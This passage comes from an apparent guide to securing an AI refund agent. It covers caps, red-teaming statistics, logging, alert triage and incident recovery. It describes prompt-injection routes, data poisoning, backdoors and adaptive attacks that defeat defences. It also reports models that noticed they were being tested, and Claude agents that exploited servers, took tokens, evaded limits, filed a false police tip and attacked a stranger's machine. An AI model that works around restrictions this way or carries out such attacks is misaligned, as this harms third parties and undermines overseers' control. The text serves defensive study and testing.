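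The refund service has to keep the running total itself, because the agent could get it wrong. It should check the total and reserve the money in a single step, or 100 simultaneous requests could all pass the check before any of their refunds are added to the total. The cap should cover any 24-hour period, because if it reset each calendar day, an attacker could take $30,000 just before midnight and another $30,000 just after.

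An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose, making honest customers wait until a person released more money. And the cap doesn't stop slow theft. If one conversation in a thousand ended in a fraudulent $100 refund, the retailer would lose $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, without reaching the cap on a normal day. Checking claims about late parcels against the courier's records would prevent some of this, since those records don't depend on what the email says.

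### Whether agents should do only low-risk tasks

The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out this design. Order records contain names and addresses, so on a strict reading the agent's work is sensitive even if the refunds are small. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk over efficiency. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

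Some in the industry favour fewer general restrictions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told NIST in March, before the agencies published their guidance, that blanket regulation could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. OpenAI argues that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. This is a real danger, since a support worker who can't use an approved agent may paste customers' emails into a free chatbot. CCIA and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in wider use of agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to the NIST consultation that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, but that could equally be an argument for better security.

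The advice's intended audience is also somewhat unclear. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes it as aimed at high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, though Forrester expects other organisations to adopt it. The agencies include industry in their audience.

Some of the agencies have also given less strict versions of this advice, in which "low-risk" mostly describes where to begin. In July the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as confidence grows. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that the UK's NCSC called for "scalable adoption" that starts small.

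The strict version makes most sense where a single mistake is serious and hard to reverse, such as changing the bank account that receives a supplier's payments. The risk of a refund agent depends largely on its limits. If it could lose at most $30,000 in a day and can access only one customer's orders at a time, it is arguably low-risk for a retailer that can absorb the loss, whereas an agent that could lose $4 million in a day is not. The retailer could start with an agent that only looks up orders and drafts refunds for staff to approve. It could then allow automatic refunds of up to $20, and raise the limit towards $100 as it learns how the agent behaves with real customers.

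## Testing against attack before release and after every major change

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The retailer needs it to decide whether its agent can move from drafting refunds to paying them. Testing can show that an attack works but can't rule out others, so a system that passes may still be vulnerable, especially if the testers only used a fixed list of known attacks.

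### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI requires testing before release and fresh evaluations of downloaded models, but only recommends independent testers and new tests after a major update. It also requires developers and operators to revisit their threat modelling whenever a new or changed setting creates a security risk.

A retailer that rewrote its system prompt would therefore have to reconsider the threats, but it could arguably conform without trying any new attacks. The standard also doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what result is good enough.

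There may be no accepted answer yet. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked writing specifications for rigorous red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming.)

### A minimum test

The retailer starts with a threat model, which lists who might attack the agent, what they want, and how their text could reach the model. The most likely attacker is a customer who wants an undeserved refund, but someone might also want another customer's address. An attacker's text can arrive in chat messages, emails, help pages, delivery notes stored with an order, or the courier's tracking messages. Delivery notes and tracking messages are easy to miss because they look like the retailer's own data.

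Next, the retailer chooses six forbidden outcomes, which appear in the release rule at the end of this section. Where possible, these should be events that a program can check, such as "the agent paid more than $200", because people will disagree about whether a reply was "unsafe".

Public catalogues help with writing the test cases. MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to the ATT&CK database, covers attacks on AI systems. The OWASP AI Exchange, from a software security non-profit, is a guide to AI threats and controls. ETSI lists both as references. Both catalogues describe types of attack, so the retailer still has to turn each relevant entry into an actual email or help page aimed at one of its forbidden outcomes. Six outcomes and five routes make 30 combinations, and ten different attacks on each make 300 test cases.

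Testers should run these tests in the development environment, with its invented orders, on a complete copy of the system, including the exact model file, prompts, filters and tools that will go live. Testing the model alone can miss serious problems. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in September 2026, gives an example. When certain safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one test on coding tasks, 56.87% of attacks succeeded, all through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong.

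The testers should judge each attempt by what the refund service and the database recorded, because the agent's reply may look innocent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which participants made 8,648 successful attacks. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed this.

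Some outcomes can be tested without the model. A programmer can call the refund and order functions directly, as if an attacker controlled every word the model wrote, and request $200.01, someone else's order, or 100 refunds at once. Apart from timing problems, ordinary code treats the same request the same way every time, so if it rejects a request for another customer's order, that is much better evidence than 300 failed attack emails.

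For the outcomes that do depend on the model, the retailer should add an automated attacker, a program that revises each attack after a failure and tries again. Then two or three people should spend at least a day trying to cause the forbidden outcomes in any way they like. At least one of them should have had no part in building the agent, because builders tend to test for problems they have already thought of. The testers should see the system prompt and the list of tools, because the retailer can't count on these staying secret, even if an outsider might need weeks to work them out.

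When an attack works, removing a permission is usually a better fix than rewording the prompt. The retailer then has to repeat the attack several times, because an attack can fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row by luck only about 3% of the time, so five failures are much better evidence of a fix than one. Testers should also try new wordings of the attack and run some ordinary conversations to check that honest customers can still get refunds.

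### What a clean result is worth

If none of the 300 attacks succeeds, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1% per attempt, provided the trials are independent. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, no successes in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the success rate.

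A 1% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Under the retailer's limit of 60 messages an hour, one account could make 100 attempts in less than two hours, and those attempts would make up only 0.5% of the day's conversations.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate | In 1,000 attempts |
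|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Running 3,000 automated tests should be easy for a system that handles 20,000 conversations a day. But if those tests only repeat the same ten emails, they would reveal very little about how the system handles a different one. The total can also hide weak spots. Each of the retailer's 30 combinations got only ten attempts, and no successes in ten attempts gives an upper bound of 26% on the attack success rate for that combination.

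The same applies to one of the best results Anthropic has published. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, in 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts at each. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3% over all 1,100 attempts, but again 26% for any single scenario. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so they were not tailored to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

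Results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks got through on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be practically certain to get through within 200 attempts. That calculation overstates the risk, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

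### Attackers who adapt

The formula can also understate the risk, which matters more. The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can look for something the testers didn't think of, learn from each failure, and reuse whatever works. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound without making such an attacker less likely to succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences based on special prompts, a fixed set of attacks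 had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the tailored attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in some experiments, full access to the model. Someone seeking a $100 refund would rarely put in that much effort. But the retailer's original model is public, so attackers have full access to a model very close to the real target, and one person who finds a working attack can share it with thousands of others.

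*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. Vendors and researchers still often test against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope, and mentions one defence whose evaluation didn't consider tailored attacks. Before buying a filter, the retailer should ask whether the people who tested it knew how it worked and could keep trying to get past it.

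Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 both ways. In a fixed set of 1,804 existing attacks, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0%. In a test on 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, and a stronger version produced the 56.87% mentioned above. These scenarios were different from the fixed set, and Gray Swan, the security company that built the attacker, had trained it on them. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that favours the attacker much more than real conditions do.

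Adding a scanner for injected instructions reduced the 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The scanner made attacks slower and more conspicuous, which helps if someone is watching, but an attacker who kept trying would still have succeeded in almost every scenario.

### Results of large public contests

Gray Swan has also run two large contests with government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the second.

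| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Success rates | 5.7% of sessions for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

The contests counted success differently, so the lower rates in the later one don't prove that models improved. Participants in both contests broke every model. In 2025, indirect attacks worked almost five times as often as direct ones, so a retailer that tests only its chat window would probably miss its biggest weakness.

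Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the later contest. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

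Attacks that beat strong models also tended to work on weaker ones. Those that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The retailer's open-weight model may well be one of the weaker ones, so criminals could potentially use attacks that others developed for a more expensive model. More capable models were not reliably safer in either contest.

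Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually do worse. But each attack had to work in a single turn, while a customer can keep talking. Companies have since released models that resist these attacks much better. Still, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the later contest, says tests have to keep changing because attackers change their methods. The retailer should add new attacks to its set at least every few months.

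### Models that recognise tests

Some models appear to notice when someone is testing them. In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 stated a suspicion that they were in a test at a higher rate than other recent Claude models. Their behaviour in real use is therefore less predictable, according to Anthropic.

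A model that says it suspects a test may still behave as usual, and a model could also suspect a test without saying so. It is unclear how much of this applies to a small open-weight model that answers customers' emails. Still, the retailer can easily make its tests less obvious. Invented orders should look like real ones, not like order number 12345 from a customer called "Test User 7", and testers should mix attacks with ordinary complaints. The direct calls to the refund and order functions avoid the problem because no model is involved.

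### Retesting after updates

ETSI doesn't define a "major" update. For the retailer, the term should cover a new or retrained model, a different compressed version, a new tool or wider permission, and any change to the refund rules in the system prompt. Because the retailer retrains its model every month, it has to automate most of the retest. The 300 cases and the automated attacker can run overnight after each retraining. People need to attack the system again when the base model or the tools change, and perhaps once a year otherwise.

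A newer model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the new model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection and that Anthropic had not reported this prominently enough. Both could be fair, since the result depends on the test.

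Instructions may also stop working as intended after a model upgrade. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model behaves differently from earlier ones, and has sections on approval rules and on instructions written for older models. For example, a retailer's instruction about when the agent should ask for approval may have a different effect on the new model, even if the wording is unchanged.

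The retailer's downloaded model changes only when the retailer changes it. If a competitor rents a model over the internet, the supplier may be able to replace the model or adjust its filters and default settings without notice. Even professional testers can miss such a change. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier results for Claude models, labelled "without thinking", came from models that had been reasoning before they answered. A new default had turned reasoning on whenever the tester didn't specify a setting.

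ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, so that customers can try a new model before it replaces the old one. Operators, however, are required to tell end-users before they update a model, which they can't do if they don't know the developer is changing it. An operator should ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract, specify every setting explicitly, and record which version answered each request.

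It should also run a small set of attacks every day to catch changes the supplier didn't announce. If it runs 50 attacks that normally all fail and the success rate rises to 5%, the chance of at least one success on the first day is about 92%. If the rate rises to only 1%, the chance is about 39%, so a small change might take several days to show up. Including some ordinary customer requests would help, because a replaced model will often answer those differently too. If the daily test finds a change, the competitor can switch its agent to drafting refunds until it has repeated the full test.

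### A release rule for the support agent

A pass mark for release, such as blocking 99% of attacks, doesn't account for how serious each failure is. An agent that revealed customers' addresses in three of 300 tests would pass, while one that was rude in four would fail. Adding 700 old attacks that no longer work would also raise the first agent's score to 99.7% without making it safer. Pass marks are still easy to check and useful for comparing versions on the same set of attacks.

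The ranking of two models can reverse when the attacker changes. On Anthropic's coding scenarios, the weaker of two automated attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Claude Opus 5. A maximum success rate of 5% on the first test would have rejected Fable 5.1, even though it resisted the stronger attacker better.

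A severity-based decision starts from what a successful attack would do. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of misbehaving agents, notes that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. The retailer can rate successful attacks in a similar way. For example, an instruction that works in any email is worse than one that needs a rare type of order. These judgements are less objective than a percentage, and people with a launch date to meet may be tempted to be too lenient, so the retailer should define the severity categories before testing begins.

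| Forbidden outcome | Severity | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's details | Critical | One success blocks release |
| It exceeds a refund limit | Critical | One success blocks release |
| It sends money or a message to the wrong person | Critical | One success blocks release |
| It pays an undeserved refund within the limits | Serious | The success rate determines what it may pay automatically |
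| It promises something the refund policy doesn't offer | Serious | Fix before release if testers can repeat it |
| It insults a customer or reveals its system prompt | Minor | Record it and fix it in the next version |

Revealing the system prompt is minor only if it contains no passwords or other secrets. For most of the critical outcomes, the fix belongs in the code around the model. The exception is an address the model memorised in training, which the retailer can remove only by retraining on cleaned data or going back to an earlier model.

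No test could show that the agent will never pay an undeserved refund. If the automated attacker or the human testers succeed in more than 1% of attempts, the agent only drafts refunds. Otherwise, it can pay up to $20 automatically, and the retailer considers raising that limit towards $100 after three months of live use and another full test. If attackers then make 1,000 attempts a day and 1% succeed at $20 each, the retailer loses $200 a day. If the test was badly wrong and every attempt works, it loses $20,000 a day, which is below the daily cap of $30,000.

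Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should make the final decision. The approval covers one exact combination of model, prompts, filters, tools and permissions, and it lapses at the next major change.

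## Logging and monitoring a running system

Limits and tests miss some problems that appear only in use. A fraudster who gets $100 from one conversation in a thousand never reaches the daily cap, and a hidden backdoor may stay inactive for months until it is triggered. To catch these, the retailer has to record what its agent does and have someone check the records. Checking is harder than recording because real attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Full records also contain a lot of customers' private information.

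### What to record

An investigator should be able to pick any refund and work out why the agent paid it. The log therefore has to contain the model's original inputs and outputs. Rerunning the conversation isn't enough, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out. This invented entry is for a refund that a customer obtained with a hidden instruction.

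| Item | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and user | 4 December 2026, 14:02:11 UTC; customer 48213, logged in | To put events in order and find the person's other conversations |
| Input | The original email, with its formatting | To see that one sentence was in white type |
| Retrieved text | Order record; help page on late parcels, version 12 | To rule out an instruction planted in the help page |
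| Versions | Hashes of the model, system prompt and chat template | To check whether a recent change played a part |
| Tool calls | Order lookup; refund request, reason "late parcel" | To see what the agent tried, including calls the code refused |
| Permission | 15-minute token for this customer's orders | To see which rule allowed the action |
| Approval | $150 approved by a named reviewer after four seconds | To judge whether the reviewer read the request |
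| Reply | Full text sent to the customer | To compare what the agent wrote with what it did |

The refund service should keep its own log, separate from the agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the part of the system an organisation monitors, and recommends comparing agents' reports with independent logs. If the agent's log shows 400 refunds and the refund service's shows 430, something other than the agent may have issued the other 30.

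Storage should be cheap for a text-only agent. At 50 kilobytes each, a day's 20,000 conversations take up 1 gigabyte. The retailer can reduce this by storing each help page once and logging only its version number.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The code around the model should write the log and send each entry to a separate server where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. This is ordinary good practice. A draft ETSI standard for network management systems, not AI, also places write-only log storage outside the system it records. The draft includes checks on the system's clocks. If a refund service's clock ran two minutes slow, the log could show a payment before the email that caused it.

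Log entries still have to be deleted sometimes, for example when a customer's data reaches the end of its storage period. Scheduled deletion can run automatically, but the Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring a person's approval before any other deletion. The retailer can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry is altered or removed, the hash in the next entry no longer matches.

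An attacker who controls the code that writes the log can still add false entries, and the server will preserve them. This is another reason to have the refund service's separate record.

### Logs that nobody reads

EN 304 223 requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them or track changes in performance. The retailer could therefore meet the requirement and still learn of a fraud from its accountant six months later, even though its logs showed how the money was lost. The logging provision also doesn't specify what an entry must contain or how long to keep it. A sensible minimum would require analysis, with a named person responsible for it and a deadline for reviewing each alert.

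Even a leading AI company can take months to notice something in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

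Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police, who had known nothing about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The website's spam handling, not Anthropic's monitoring, therefore kept the tip from investigators. Anthropic had a transcript and concluded from it that the model was probably writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The transcript was good enough to explain the event, but nobody had acted on it for ten weeks.

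Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal describes several:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there.
- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
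- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file and used them to query a local government's map server directly.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set partly to block injection attacks.

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. It found three of the earlier incidents in July by reviewing stored transcripts. A fourth happened in January but became public only in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. In that case, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to exit before it attacked a stranger's machine. A simple alert for repeated failures might have led a person to intervene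 before the attack.

Anthropic has since moved some of its monitoring to before an action runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the new measures blocked every case in the October report, but the company already knew about those cases, so the tests are weak evidence that the measures would block a new one.

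Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert interviewed by Reuters who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed. This is plausible, since Anthropic expects to report more cases as it scans more transcripts. A company that never searches its logs won't find incidents to disclose, so a short list of incidents is not good evidence that a system is safe.

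### What to watch for

The retailer can start with tool calls, because it knows what normal ones look like. A typical conversation might involve one or two order lookups, and about 2% end in a refund. Thirty lookups in one conversation, or a refund with no lookup before it, should trigger an alert. An alert should also go out if the agent immediately retries a rejected refund request with a different reason or order number, and someone should find out why it did. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests flagging differences between stated intentions and observed behaviour, such as when the agent tells a customer that it can't help while the refund service records a payment.

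Changes to the agent's permissions are easier to check. They should happen only a few times a year, so a person can compare each one with a written request. The retailer should also get an alert if anyone uses the agent's credentials from a machine other than the agent's servers, because a thief with those credentials could otherwise pass for the agent.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. The Norwegian Directorate of Health considers model drift particularly important to monitor, and says more autonomous systems need more extensive monitoring. The retailer's model weights stay fixed between monthly retrainings, but its customers, products and help pages change, and each retraining could introduce behaviour planted through poisoned data.

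Suppose attackers obtain 20 extra refunds a day, one for every thousand conversations. The retailer normally pays about 400 a day, and if that number varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 20 (the square root of 400). An extra 20 would look like an ordinary busy day. Over 30 days, the extra refunds would total 600, against an expected 12,000 with a standard deviation of about 110, which is far too many to be chance. Real refunds also rise and fall with sales and faulty products, so the retailer should track refunds as a share of orders, separately for each refund reason. A steady rise in payments for late parcels, with no change in the courier's delivery times, would be a strong sign of fraud.

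The same problem arises with attempts to copy the model. If a conversation averages five messages, normal traffic is 100,000 messages a day. A competitor who collected 100,000 answers in one day would double that day's traffic, but one who spread the work over a month would add only about 3%. Better signs are accounts that ask many questions but never place an order, or groups of new accounts that work systematically through similar questions.

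ETSI also recommends monitoring a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, where this would help with security. The retailer could do this because it runs the model itself. But this monitoring requires specialist skills, and most small organisations should get the simpler alerts working first.

### Two hundred false alarms for two real attacks

Suppose two of the 20,000 daily conversations are real attacks. The retailer buys a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. On an average day, it catches 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 attacks and raises 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 flags a real attack, even though the detector classifies about 99% of conversations correctly.

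The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. If each alert takes five minutes to check, 202 alerts take almost 17 hours, more than a full working day for two people. Staff who find nothing in the first hundred will probably stop reading carefully, as reviewers do with approval requests.

| Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time |
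|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% | 17 hours |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% | 19 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one person can check every alert in a morning. But reducing false alarms usually means making the detector less sensitive, so it also misses more attacks. If detection fell to 80%, as in the third row, the retailer would miss about 146 attacks a year instead of 37. That may still be the better choice, because a detector that catches 95% of attacks is of little use if nobody reads its alerts.

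The last row assumes the retailer requires two separate signals, such as suspicious wording and an unusual tool call, each with the original rates of 95% and 1%. If the signals were independent, both would fire in about 90% of attacks and 0.01% of honest conversations. In practice they would overlap, since an angry customer who demands a refund three times could trigger both.

The retailer can measure its false-alarm rate within days, because it has plenty of legitimate conversations. It can measure the detection rate only on attacks it already knows about, so a vendor's 95% detection rate may be much lower against an attacker who adapts.

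Two attacks a day might be a high estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's July review found its three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would also have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs. The runs were security tests rather than customer conversations, so the retailer's rate could be quite different, but it should still expect most of its alerts to be false.

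### Ranking alerts by possible harm

The retailer can prioritize its 202 alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and reviewing high-risk incidents first. The alert counts in this example are invented.

| What the log shows | Alerts a day | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to reach another customer's data, exceed a limit or change a permission | 6 | Pause the agent's tools in that conversation; a person looks within 15 minutes |
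| A refund paid or awaiting approval | 30 | Check the same day, largest amounts first |
| Suspicious wording, but no refund or forbidden request | 166 | Read a random 20 |

Staff now read 56 alerts in under five hours, and reach the six most urgent in the first half hour. An attack that obtains a refund falls into one of the first two groups. Most attacks in the third group will have failed, but the random sample still shows what attackers are trying.

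This ranking can miss leaks of personal data if it is based only on tool calls. An agent can reveal an address it memorised in training without calling a tool, and that conversation would end up in the largest and least-read group. The retailer should therefore scan replies for addresses and phone numbers that don't belong to the customer, and move conversations with matches to the top.

Automatic pauses make sense for the first group because people respond slowly. The agent handles about 14 conversations a minute, so if someone opens an alert two hours late, nearly 1,700 more conversations will have started. If the alarm is false, pausing the tools in a single conversation inconveniences one customer. Switching off refunds for everyone is a bigger step and belongs in the incident plan for confirmed attacks.

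### Full logs and customers' privacy

A complete log is the most useful kind for investigators, but it also exposes the most information about customers. People tell a support agent where they live, when they will be away, and sometimes that they need a new mattress because of back surgery. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the sensitive information gathered in agent systems makes them attractive targets, and a complete log adds another copy of that information. The data-use notice that ETSI requires should therefore tell customers about the log and any employees who read it. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR also generally forbid keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

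Deleting all logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of the Philadelphia tip six weeks before anyone found it, though it would satisfy many privacy advocates. Keeping logs for six months, the AI Act's minimum for deployers of high-risk systems, would have preserved the evidence in that case but probably not in the January break-in.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The first contains times, customer numbers, versions, tool calls, permissions and approvals, but no message text, and the retailer might keep it for two years. The second contains the full emails and replies, which the retailer encrypts and deletes after six months unless they belong to an open investigation. If the retailer discovers a fraud after a year, it can still use the first log to find out who received the money and which model version was running, but it will no longer have the wording of the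 attack.

The retailer can remove card numbers before storing anything, since an investigator rarely needs them. Names and addresses are harder to remove, because someone investigating a leak has to know whose address the agent revealed. In the longer-lived log, the retailer can replace each address with a code computed using a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an investigator can check whether a reply contained another customer's address without seeing the address itself. Staff who handle alerts should see only the flagged conversations, and the system should log each time someone opens a full transcript.

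## Responding to an incident and restoring a safe version

When monitoring finds a real problem, the retailer has to stop its agent, find the cause and go back to a version it can trust. Restoring an AI system is harder than restoring ordinary software, because the cause may be one sentence in a document or a few hundred examples in a training set, and copies of either can survive a restore. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in June to test their response plans, assume that breaches will occur, and focus on quickly containing and recovering from them.

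### The order of an incident plan

A plan for the support agent could have seven steps:

1. Decide whether the event looks like an attack, an error or an unintended action.
2. Stop the agent by withdrawing its credentials and tools.
3. Preserve prompts, stored memory and logs.
4. Find out what else the agent touched.
5. Restore a safe version.
6. Notify the people and authorities who need to know.
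7. Add the incident to the tests.

The steps overlap in practice. Many legal deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, so one person should track them from the beginning.

Suppose the agent has paid refunds it shouldn't have. A fraudster may have planted an instruction, an employee may have made a mistake in a help page, or the agent may have worked around a restriction by itself. The payments look the same in all three cases. The team should spend only a few minutes looking for the cause and treat an unclear case as an attack, since the next steps are the same. The cause affects later decisions, such as whether to call the police or reset passwords.

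The retailer has to withdraw the agent's access in the services it calls, starting with the permission to pay refunds, because a model told to stop may be following someone else's instructions. Existing tokens expire within 15 minutes, but the software that issues them must stop issuing new ones, and someone has to cancel any refunds still waiting at the payment provider. If nothing suggests a data leak, the agent can keep answering questions about parcels. Switching it off completely would send staff about 14 conversations a minute. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls that organisations may need. Whoever is on duty overnight needs the authority to interrupt or halt the agent without first contacting the head of customer support.

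Next, the team copies the logs, prompts, help pages and anything the agent has stored. Restarting a server first could erase temporary files that an investigator needs. The retailer should also suspend its scheduled deletion of old messages.

The retailer should keep refunds switched off based on the evidence in the log, even if nobody can reproduce the fault. Engineers usually try to reproduce a fault before they fix it, but failing to do so can mislead them here. If the agent makes a certain mistake in one of every 200 identical conversations, there is a 78% chance that the mistake won't appear in any of 50 reruns.

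To find what else the agent touched, the team can search for other conversations that involved the same help page, customer account, model version or odd phrase. It should also check every system that accepted the agent's credentials.

### Restoring a safe version

To return an AI system to a safe version, the retailer has to restore a matching set of model weights, prompts, tool settings, help pages and stored memory. A planted instruction can come back through any part the retailer misses. For example, the software that finds relevant help pages usually keeps its own copy of their text in a search index, so correcting a page has no effect until the index updates. Many support systems also save a short summary of each conversation and add it to the prompt when the customer returns. If a summary records that "damaged boxes qualify for a refund", the system can keep using that false policy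 after the page is corrected.

An attack could also affect the model through the retailer's monthly retraining. Customers who receive money they weren't owed tend to give five stars, so the conversations from an attack could end up in next month's training data.

If the training data is poisoned, the retailer must find out when the bad examples first arrived. Suppose it discovers in December that a group of fake accounts began contributing in September. Every model trained on data from September onwards is suspect, so the retailer goes back to the one trained on August's conversations. It can then remove the fake accounts' conversations from the later datasets and retrain. The August model still needs testing against current attacks, because it may have weaknesses that the retailer has since fixed.

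If the original download contained a backdoor, every fine-tuned version may contain it too. The retailer then needs either a different model or a replacement from the publisher, who isn't obliged to provide one. Until the retailer has tested a replacement, the safest option may be to keep the same model but reduce its permissions, so that it drafts replies and refunds for staff to send.

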